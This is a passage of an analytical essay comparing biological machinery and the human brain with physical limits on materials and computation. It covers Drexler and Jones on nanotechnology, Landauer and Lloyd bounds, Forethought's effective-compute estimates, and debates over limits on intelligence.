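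Drexler generalised the argument in a paper on evolutionary capacity. According to Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009), he held that an evolvable system must regularly tolerate structural changes without compensating changes elsewhere in the system, and must keep working and stay competitive after each one. Most machines fail this test. If one piston becomes slightly wider and its cylinder does not, the engine seizes.

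Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* makes the good counterargument that mutations occur in the genome, not the body. One mutation that affects growth can lengthen a limb's bones, muscles and blood vessels together. A body with closely fitting parts could therefore evolve if its genome happened to coordinate the changes. A freely rotating wheel needs a closely fitting bearing, and such wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at molecular scale. So the need for coordinated changes makes some designs rare but does not rule them out.

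### How weak bonds became an example

Yudkowsky and Soares's most disputed example is the weakness of protein. A carbon-carbon bond has an energy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 120 kT at room temperature. They say the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are ten to several hundred times weaker, or about 12 kT at most and often less than 1 kT. They think natural selection favoured weak forces because a small mutation in a loosely folded protein often leaves it working, and occasionally makes it work better. A random change to a tightly bonded structure is less likely to be useful.

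The LessWrong discussion *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* took up objections to Yudkowsky's frequent description of proteins as held together by "static cling". A protein's chain is covalently bonded from end to end, but its folds depend mostly on hydrogen bonds, which are stronger than "static cling" suggests, and on the tendency of oily parts to avoid water. Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are as weak as the tape.

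That is a fair answer about flesh, but the ratio of bond strengths doesn't reliably show how much better an artificial material could be. One commenter, a physicist, guessed that the best possible carbon composite would outperform bone, tooth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Another noted that bone absorbs more energy than ordinary diamond before it cracks, although some specially structured diamonds are much tougher than bone.

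The limits of evolution give good reason to think that organisms are not optimal, but they do not show how large the shortfall is. The shortfall depends on what one measures. ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, wastes very little energy. If a motor is already 90 per cent efficient, a replacement can deliver at most about 11 per cent more work from the same energy.

Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast, according to Yudkowsky and Soares. The biologist in the *For FAI* discussion attributes part of this advantage to petroleum and heavy industry. A bird has to grow its own muscles, fuel them with food it can find, and reproduce. The comparison therefore shows how much becomes possible when designers can drop some of these requirements, not how much better engineers are than evolution at solving the same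 problem. The same applies to brains, since an artificial mind need not fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts.

### The artificial red blood cell

Freitas's artificial red blood cell is the best-known attempt to calculate how far an organ or cell falls short of physical limits. In an article on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he says he did this "design analysis" in 1995 and 1996. Nobody has built one of the cells. Each would consist of 18 billion precisely arranged atoms (Freitas 2000, *Species Respirocytes*), while the largest pattern of carbon that CBN had assembled by 2026 contains 18 atoms.

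The claim that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells comes mainly from the pressure inside it. A natural red cell contains about 280 million haemoglobin molecules, each of which can carry four oxygen molecules. That is about 1.1 billion oxygen molecules in 90 cubic microns, or 12 million per cubic micron. At body temperature and 1,000 atmospheres, an ideal gas would contain

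P ÷ kT ≈ (1.01 × 10⁸) ÷ (4.28 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁸ molecules per cubic metre,

which is 24 billion per cubic micron, or about 2,000 times as many. Real oxygen packs less tightly than an ideal gas at this pressure, and the walls, machinery and carbon dioxide store would take up much of the space. Even so, a factor of 236 looks reasonable for the tank. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person with these cells could hold their breath for about four hours.

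The pumps are more doubtful than the tank because they would have to take oxygen and glucose from the blood and keep out everything else. In a debate with Phoenix on Soft Machines, Jones argued that the most sensitive kinds of molecular recognition would be difficult or impossible in covalently bonded systems. In 2005 he listed a selective valve or pump among six things that advocates should work out in detail. In a later interview with *h+ Magazine*, quoted in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he said he knew of no progress on it.

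Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design might not work, but think some other replacement for red cells could. The figure of 236 still depends on some design having working pumps.

Oxygen delivery is the function of the whole cell, so a transistor's switching speed, which describes only a component, is not a comparable figure for thought.

### Jones's case for soft machines

In *Right and wrong lessons from biology* (2006, reprinted on Soft Machines), Jones describes two extreme readings of cell biology. Some engineers think cells show what random design can do with unsuitable materials, so rational design with better materials should easily beat them. The opposite view is that evolution searches very effectively, and that cells are close to the best possible machines for their surroundings. Jones's view is between the two, but much closer to the second for machines in warm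 water.

He had made the case more fully in August 2004, in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. He argued there that small machines work in conditions for which ordinary engineering is a poor preparation. One of these is the effect of viscosity, which engineers measure with the Reynolds number:

Re = ρvL ÷ μ,

where ρ is the density of the fluid, μ its viscosity, v the speed of the object and L its length. For a 100-metre submarine moving at 10 metres a second, Re is about a billion. For a one-micron device moving at 10 microns a second, it is about 10⁻⁵. The submarine would coast a long way with its engine off, but the device would stop within less than the width of an atom.

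Cells use the random motion that would interfere with a rigid machine. In self-assembly, molecules drift until they meet partners that fit. If each point of contact contributes 5 kT, a molecule that fits badly and touches at one point has about a one-in-150 chance of escaping at each attempt, so it soon comes loose. A molecule that touches at ten points is held by 50 kT, the same margin that Drexler requires for his machines, and hardly ever escapes. Covalent bonds of 120 kT would make even a wrong match permanent. Proteins also change shape when another molecule binds to them, which lets them act as motors, switches and sensors. Both mechanisms need forces weak enough for heat to overcome, so the weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares see in protein is part of what makes it useful.

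Jones concludes that engineers should copy biology's soft designs if they want advanced nanotechnology. In the *h+ Magazine* interview he says that biology "doesn't at all support" the mechanical approach as the best one. This is a strong objection to treating ribosomes as evidence for diamond machinery, but a weaker one to Drexler's calculations, which concern factories in a vacuum.

The objection does not carry over well to brains, and Jones's own remarks suggest the opposite. In his blog post *If biology is so smart*, he argues that biological designs are closer to optimal the nearer they are to the nanoscale. Molecular machines evolved first, so evolution has had the longest time to improve them and began with the fewest leftovers from earlier designs. Larger structures such as the eye had to reuse parts that evolved for something else. The brain is also a large structure, and the abilities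 that distinguish people from other animals are among its newest. By Jones's reasoning, it should be further from optimal than a ribosome.

In the 2006 essay, Jones also concedes that biology makes little use of electrons moving over more than a few nanometres. Its longer-range electrical signals, including those in neurons, depend mostly on ions, which are much heavier. Jones was not writing about intelligence in either remark, but he identifies a medium that computers use and evolution has hardly explored.

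Even if neurons were as well suited to warm, wet tissue as ribosomes are, and no brain could do much better on the same energy, that would restrict only machines that had to work under the same conditions. How close the brain comes to physical limits on energy use is a separate calculation.

### Carrico's objection

In June 2007 the blogger Michael Anissimov asked a critic of Drexler how anyone could doubt Drexler when living organisms exist, since he was only talking about "artificial, programmable ribosomes". Dale Carrico, a writer critical of futurism, answered in Amor Mundi's *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007) that the word "artificial" hid the whole difficulty. Organisms exist and the proposed machines do not, and that gap makes the argument an analogy rather than a valid deduction. Carrico thought the analogy could make a broad idea plausible, but could not show that a technology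 was practical, inevitable or close.

He is right about the logic. Ribosomes are already programmable, so a machine that deserves the extra word must differ from them in some other way, and ribosomes don't prove that a machine with that difference is possible. To show that it is, Drexler's supporters need the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which would be no weaker if ribosomes had never existed. Ribosomes are mainly useful in the argument for refuting the claim that no machine could build with molecular precision.

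Carrico applied the same criticism to AI. He accepted as "reasonable enough" that if consciousness is not supernatural, science should in principle be able to describe it. He objected when people concluded from this that AI would be built within 20 years, then postponed the date as each deadline passed. He was disputing the attainment claim, not the permission claim. His criticism is also easier to answer for brains than for ribosomes, because the simulation argument covers the change of material, and AI systems that already outperform people at particular tasks are themselves existence proofs. AI has yet to reach better-than-human ability across most tasks.

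A materials scientist reached a similar judgment in *For FAI*. He could think of many objections to molecular nanotechnology but very few to AI at or above human level, and he worried that linking the two made AI sound less credible.

### Self-repair and other unmatched abilities

Engineers still can't match some of what organisms do. Cells constantly break down and rebuild their own parts, using a steady supply of energy and material. In a comment under his 2006 essay, Jones says that human technology has few or no equivalents of this. Being made of soft material also helps cells renew themselves. A cell can cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, while a machine would have to break bonds of 120 kT to take apart a broken diamond part.

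This counts against the idea that engineers will surpass biology at everything once they have better materials. Jones makes the related point that small organisms generally need toughness and the ability to heal more than they need strength, so comparing strength alone favours the engineer. None of this shows that artificial self-repair is impossible, since organisms prove that self-repair can be done in soft materials.

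A factory could replace worn parts, as airlines do, instead of repairing itself. Replacement is a less convincing solution for a device in the bloodstream, which would have to last for a long time without servicing. The problem is even smaller for artificial minds than for factories, because when a processor fails, its operators can run a copy of the program on another one. People cannot do that with a brain. The change of material gives machines this advantage without any improvement in how they think.

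## How far brains and chips are from the physical limits of computation

Physical law sets a minimum on the energy a computer must use, and maximums on how fast its signals can travel and how many operations it can carry out each second. These limits rest on very different assumptions about the machine. In 2025 the best chips were about six and a half orders of magnitude short of the most commonly used limit on energy, and about 35 orders of magnitude short of the most extreme limit on speed. The usual unit of work is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

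### The cost of erasing a bit

The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, is named after Rolf Landauer of IBM. Seth Lloyd of MIT explains the reason for it in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Physical law never lets two different states of the world merge into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the difference between the two earlier states has to survive somewhere. Usually it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At 300 K the amount is at least

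kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J,

so one joule pays for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Cooling the computer does not get around this limit, because the limit depends on the temperature of the surroundings. At 4 K, each erasure would release only 1/75 as much heat as at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator would release 75 joules into a 300 K room for every joule it removed from the computer.

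The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, so in principle it can work without giving off any heat. An AND gate does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, which lose no information. Calculating a computation's minimum heat from the Landauer limit therefore requires knowing how many bits each operation erases.

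### Signal speed and the ultimate laptop

No signal can travel faster than light, which restricts the size of a fast machine more than its total output. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. A signal moving at 75 metres a second takes about two milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, and light travels 600 kilometres in that time. If a machine ran ten thousand times as fast as a brain, and signals had to cross it in a ten-thousandth of the time, it could be no more than 60 metres across.

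Lloyd asked how many operations a second one kilogram of matter could perform if its designer had complete control over it. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ ÷ 2E to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations a second. Lloyd took E to be the whole energy of the mass, mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules:

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

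An H100 performs about 10¹⁵.

To reach Lloyd's figure, the machine would have to turn all its matter into energy and use all of that energy for logic. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through the machine to remove the errors, roughly the Sun's output.

This bound is too remote to guide engineering, because nobody knows of a material or a method of control that would work under such conditions. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers it by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation, but even changes that large don't affect chip design. Lloyd also calculates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each of its 10²⁵ atomic nuclei held one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second.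 Even a machine with a hundredth as many bits would take some 3,000 years to read out its memory at a trillion bits a second.

Lloyd's bound limits how many operations per second a machine can perform for each joule it contains, and the machine can keep that energy. The bound is also easy to confuse with a limit on energy efficiency. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) converts the quantum speed limit behind it into about 3.3 × 10³³ operations per joule and sets this beside the Landauer limit, which restricts erasures for each joule the machine gives off. The Landauer limit is the one needed to estimate how much better chips could become on a fixed supply of electricity.

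### Forethought's estimate

In March 2025 the research group Forethought published *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which it described as a rough research note. The note uses the Landauer limit in a broader estimate and measures progress in effective compute, the number of hardware operations multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. Effective compute can grow through better chips, more chips or better software.

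For chips, Forethought rounded the limit to 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule and guessed that each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. That gives a ceiling of

(3 × 10²⁰) ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

It put the best chips of the time at about 10¹³, so the gap was a factor of 3 × 10⁶, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Engineers could gain roughly two of those orders of magnitude by improving the present kind of chip, but the rest would require a different technology.

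Forethought used energy supply to estimate how many more chips people could run. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and that share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would multiply that by another billion.

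| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 6 (including 2 with present technology) | Landauer limit and a guess about erasures |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | Sunlight reaching the Earth |
| More chips, powered from space | 9 more | Total output of the Sun |
| Better software | 12 | Comparison with human learning, and judgement |
| Total on Earth | 23 | |
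| Total with all solar energy | 32 | |

Forethought rounded down at several points, and without the rounding the larger total would be about 33.

The energy figures are the easiest to check. If the economy's energy supply means energy in all forms, it comes to about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Three thousand times that is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet, and collecting it would require covering most of the surface, including the oceans, with solar panels. The Sun gives off about six billion times that amount, so a further factor of a billion is cautious. Physics permits both figures, but neither is an engineering plan. Signals between chips spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance would take up to 17 minutes, so the chips could run an enormous number of separate programs but couldn't work together as one fast machine.

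The chip figure needs only a small update for 2026. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the energy efficiency of graphics processors, which run most AI, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, 10¹³ operations per joule in March 2025 would have risen to about 1.6 × 10¹³ by December 2026. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a faster long-run trend for computation per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year. If energy efficiency had grown that fast, it would have doubled to 2 × 10¹³. The remaining gap is between 6.2 and 6.3 orders of magnitude.

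### Ten erasures per operation

Forethought reached its figure of ten by counting digits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers, or 16 bits, and puts out one number of 8 bits, so 8 bits disappear. Forethought added a couple more for intermediate steps. The ceiling depends directly on this guess:

| Erasures per operation | Ceiling, operations per joule | Gap from 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
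| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 |

Ten erasures are too few for an ordinary circuit. Even the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and his co-authors describe has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, all of which lose information as they work. A circuit could manage with ten erasures only if it carried out every intermediate step reversibly and erased the surplus bits at the end. Forethought presents its figure as a ceiling for irreversible computers, but the figure is right only if the steps within each operation are reversible.

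Ho and colleagues worked out a separate ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips. They estimated that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, and that each switch gives off between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the switching alone costs

300 × (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J.

Charging the wires between the transistors takes even more energy. Their final estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. That is about 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit, whereas Forethought's estimate was ten times the limit for a longer number.

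This is the source of Forethought's figure of two orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy for an operation grows with the square of the length of the numbers, so their ceiling for 16-bit numbers is a sixteenth of the one for 4-bit numbers, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule at that length, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. For 8-bit numbers the ceiling is 1.2 × 10¹⁵, about 120 times Forethought's 10¹³. Two orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

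### Wires, errors and reversible computing

The CMOS ceiling and Forethought's differ by more than four orders of magnitude, partly because of wiring. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. Eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would therefore barely reduce the total.

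Physical law sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, however. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space. The drive can carry its data any distance without using energy, and stopping it could in principle recover the launch energy. Ordinary wires waste energy because of how they work. Light and superconductors waste far less, but light needs components much larger than transistors, and superconductors need cooling.

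To stop heat from flipping a stored bit, a device needs an energy barrier between 0 and 1, much as Drexler's molecular parts need one to stay in position. A barrier of one electronvolt, about 39 kT, reduces the chance of a flip on each attempt to about 10⁻¹⁷. That is 56 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary transistor dissipates that energy as heat each time it switches. A better device could recover most of it, because physical law requires the device to give off only kT ln 2 for the erased bit.

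Correcting errors dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy for each wrong bit, which adds almost nothing to the total energy use if errors are rare. Lloyd's laptop would produce more heat from error correction than it could remove, but only because it performs so many operations in so small a space.

Reversible computing could exceed Forethought's ceiling. Lloyd mentions electronic circuits based on reversible logic that gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones, and the sliding rods of *Nanosystems* rely on the same principle. But a reversible machine generally loses less energy per step the more slowly it runs, so a very efficient one would need many more parts to do the same work in the same time. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* expresses doubt that reversible computing could work at the speeds that even conventional processors need. Nobody has shown that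 it can't, so known physics gives no firm upper limit on operations per joule.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on the Landauer scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". That seems right beyond the first two orders of magnitude of improvement. Engineers have a fair idea of how to get that far with transistors, but going further would require devices that recover their energy. Such devices are physically possible, but no one knows how to mass-produce them.

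### Twelve orders from software

Software makes up more than half of Forethought's total for Earth. It is the only part that could grow without new chips or power stations, but its estimate also relies least on physics.

Forethought began with human learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in all. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which gives the first five orders of magnitude.

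Forethought then added between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. This range came from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who listed ways a machine could improve on the brain. For instance, people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, learn nothing useful from much of what they see and hear, and have to share what they learn through language. This brought the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

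The first step is as uncertain as the estimates of the brain's speed. It gives seven orders of magnitude if the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, but three if the brain performs 10¹⁷. The second step is largely guesswork. Davidson asked people with relevant expertise how large some of the gains might be. Multiplied together, the upper ends of the individual ranges came to 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and coauthors cut to ten because 14 seemed extreme and might count some gains twice. Their caution was reasonable, but no measurement supports ten over 14. The Landauer limit covers only the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and no known law gives the smallest number of operations in which a machine could learn chemistry.

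As a rough comparison, Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of three to six each year. Ten years at the lower rate gives 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude. Forethought's figure requires more than twice as many orders of magnitude. That isn't absurd, but we can't tell from past progress where it will stop.

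Forethought's companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, gives a maximum of 13 orders of magnitude for software instead of 12. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, expects some further improvement but not much, because he thinks the brain's learning methods are already good and that current AI resembles them.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measured the room for improvement by estimating how many years human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, with no help from AI and no extra hardware. For the step from an AI far better than the best human AI researchers to one far better than people at every cognitive task, their middle estimate was 95 years, with an 80 per cent range from 2.4 years to a million years. They later warned that the forecast relied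 substantially on intuitive judgement. Multiplying these years by the current rate of progress would not give the improvement in orders of magnitude, because the estimate allows for research becoming harder. The estimate also covers only the time needed to reach a particular level of ability, which may be well below the maximum.

The group's later model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), does include a maximum, because in its last stage the ability of AI systems levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The group says that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. A range of a million years and a range of six orders of magnitude both reflect the lack of a theory from which to calculate the answer.

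### The brain on the same scale

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* estimates that a brain uses about 20 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 watts. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does. Published estimates commonly range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

One way to make such an estimate is to count synapses, the connections between neurons. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell estimates that an average synapse acts about once every two seconds, and that each action is equivalent to one multiplication or a few operations (fewer than ten). With the usual range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain would perform between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The calculation leaves out processing inside neurons and counts every synaptic event as useful. *The energy challenges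 of artificial superintelligence* warns that rating nervous systems in floating-point operations may be a mistake.

At 20 watts, the brain compares with chips as follows:

| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if it performs 10¹³ operations a second | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Best chips in early 2025 (Forethought) | 10¹³ |
| Brain, if it performs 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
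| CMOS ceiling, 8-bit numbers (from Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Brain, if it performs 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Forethought's ceiling, 8-bit numbers | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as the chips of early 2025 and 5.8 orders of magnitude below Forethought's ceiling. Depending on which estimate is right, the brain could be from 3.8 to 7.8 orders of magnitude below that ceiling.

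### Whether the brain is near its limits

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell later argued that it was within about one order of the limit for a machine of its size. If Yudkowsky's figure is right, machines could become vastly more efficient than brains, whereas if Cannell's is right, they would already have made most of their possible improvement by the time they matched the brain's efficiency.

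Cannell's argument rests mainly on estimates of the minimum power the brain needs for its wiring and synapses. He estimates that a signal needs up to one electronvolt of energy per nanometre of wire, which roughly matches the wires in real chips. For the brain's total length of nerve fibre, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Synapses add up signals carried by many separate charged particles. Because each particle is unreliable, a synapse needs about 100,000 of them to match the precision of an 8-bit number. He puts the minimum for all the brain's synapses at 0.1 to 1 watt as well. By his figures the brain actually uses 10 watts, which leaves little room for greater efficiency.

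He explains the brain's slowness in much the same way. If a machine like the brain ran a million times faster, at the speed of electronic circuits, its power consumption would rise from about 10 watts to 10 megawatts.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that none of this comes from thermodynamics. A machine can recover the energy it uses for reliability, move bits without loss, and multiply without noisy analog signals. By the paper's account, Cannell's method implies about 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit multiplication, whereas a digital multiplication needs at most 0.32. This difference, a factor of nearly 20,000, accounts for most of Cannell's disagreement with Yudkowsky.

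But the figure of 0.32 electronvolts has the same weakness as Forethought's ten erasures. It counts only the two input numbers that the machine discards at the end, so every step in between would have to be reversible. The ceiling of Ho and colleagues covers digital circuits that are not reversible. Scaled to 8 bits, it works out at

1 ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J,

or about 5,300 electronvolts. That is very close to Cannell's 6,000, though the two calculations are quite different and the uncertainties large enough to make the close match partly luck. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it spends about 20 times Cannell's minimum on each.

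So Cannell is probably right about machines that throw away their energy at every step, as brains and present chips do, and his critics are right about physical law. In the discussion under the reply, Cannell said he had always meant conventional computers and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He was arguing against the idea that an AI on existing chips could suddenly make itself many orders of magnitude more efficient. The conventional limit is relevant to that argument, but it doesn't determine what physics permits.

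William Levy and Victoria Calvert found in 2021 that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, according to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*. This supports Cannell's emphasis on wiring, because even perfectly efficient computation would save less than 3 per cent of the energy that the two use together. The finding does not show whether better nerve fibres or a different arrangement of neurons could reduce the energy used for communication.

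Readers of *Brain Efficiency* also objected that energy efficiency may not matter much in practice. A brain's 20 watts would cost about $17.50 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine that needed a hundred times as much power to do the same work would cost $1,750 a year to run, far less than a salary in a rich country. Cannell accepted that a machine a hundred or a thousand times less efficient than the brain could still be useful, but not one a billion times less efficient. Another reader pointed out that fast-flowing water in branching pipes could carry away 400 megawatts, so heat alone would not rule out the 10-megawatt brain.

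Machines can also use more power than a brain. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much as 50 million brains. If its chips sustained 10¹³ operations per joule, it would perform 10²² operations a second, ten million times the middle estimate for one brain. Real programs fall well short of a chip's peak speed, partly because moving data takes time and energy. Even so, machines can perform far more raw computation than a brain without being more efficient.

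## Whether limits on computation are limits on intelligence

Physicists state the limits on computers in operations per second or per joule, but people judge intelligence by results on tasks, such as winning a game, proving a theorem or designing a bridge. Nobody has a formula that converts operations into results. On some tasks a billion times as much computing makes no difference, because the best possible result is already within reach. On others a better method achieves more than any amount of hardware. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that people measure intelligence only through the problems it can solve. To find out how much room there is above human ability, one therefore has to look at particular tasks.

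### What sets the ceiling on a task

Some tasks have a best possible result. Yampolskiy's example is checkers. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program makes none, so no machine, however intelligent, can beat it. Such a limit may be well above the human level, as in checkers, or at it, as in noughts and crosses, which most adults can play perfectly.

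Other tasks require information that no amount of thought can supply. The AI researcher Toby Walsh mentions radioactive decay in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). An atom with a half-life of one hour has an even chance of decaying in the next hour. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing in its present state determines whether it will, so even the best possible forecaster would be right only half the time.

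With the weather, the information exists but nobody can measure it finely enough. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially. If errors double in a time τ, an initial error e₀ reaches the largest tolerable error E after a time

t = τ log₂(E ÷ e₀).

If τ is two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller because errors at small scales grow faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster could get closer to that limit but not far past it.

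Mathematics also limits computation. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. The best known is determining whether a program will ever stop. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence cannot get around this. If quantum mechanics describes everything in nature, a quantum computer could simulate any physical process, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. No physical system, including a superhuman mind, could then compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not. This claim, known as the physical Church–Turing thesis, is a well-supported hypothesis about the world, not a theorem.

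Many other problems are solvable in principle but take too many steps. Suppose a computer can perform 10¹⁸ steps on a task, and engineers then give it 10²³ times as many, which is Forethought's figure for all the growth possible on Earth. The largest case it can solve changes as follows:

| Steps needed for a case of size n | Largest case before | Largest case after |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴¹ |
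| n² | 10⁹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 136 |
| n! (the number of ways to order n items) | 19 | 35 |

In the last row, 23 orders of magnitude more computing lets the machine handle 16 more items. This overstates the gain, because about half of Forethought's figure comes from better software, which can't help if every step is necessary.

Walsh uses this kind of growth to argue that even exponential progress will leave many problems out of reach. He acknowledges that the theory mostly concerns the hardest cases and that AI programs often get by with shortcuts, but he says that shortcuts have limits too. His argument gained support in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture has a consequence for many optimisation problems: finding even a slightly better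 approximation than the standard method gives is NP-hard. One such problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always gets at least about 88 per cent of the best possible number, and no fast method can guarantee more if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. P ≠ NP is widely believed but was still unproved as of early December 2026.

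All these limits apply to people too. They restrict what a superhuman machine could do, but they give no reason to think the upper limit on intelligence is near the human level.

Many of the tasks people care about most, including scientific research, engineering design and mathematics, have no known ceiling on performance. In mathematics, for example, there is no perfect score, because answers keep leading to new questions. A limit may still exist, and it could be just above the level of the best people or very far above it.

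### Walsh's argument and Yampolskiy's reply

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that machines would then improve themselves exponentially. One of his reasons was an argument he called the "limits of intelligence". Any thinking machine has to obey physical laws, such as the speed of light, though he accepted that these probably restrict an electronic machine much less than a brain. He suggested that there may be further limits from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example was Dunbar's number, a supposed maximum of 100 to 250 stable relationships in a human social group. Intelligence might have a similar maximum. He saw no reason to think that people are close to it, and little reason to think that it is far above them.

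Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates, so we would expect a species with a larger brain to have a larger number. It is therefore not a very good example of a fixed limit. If anything, it suggests a limit that rises when the hardware improves.

Yampolskiy replies that limits on intelligence definitely exist but may be too far away for any machine to reach in practice. He also speculates that the constants of physics might change faster than machines improve, but no measurement has established that they change at all. His main reply is reasonable, but Walsh claims that the limit may be near, and neither of them has a way to find out how far away it is.

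They are more specific about diminishing returns. Walsh imagines an AI that redesigns itself repeatedly, with each improvement half as large as the last. However long it continues, its intelligence can at most double:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞.

Both sums are correct, but the second grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. An AI that improved this way would have no ceiling, yet after a few thousand redesigns it would barely be improving. An AI without a ceiling might therefore make little progress, while one with a high enough ceiling could still make a great deal.

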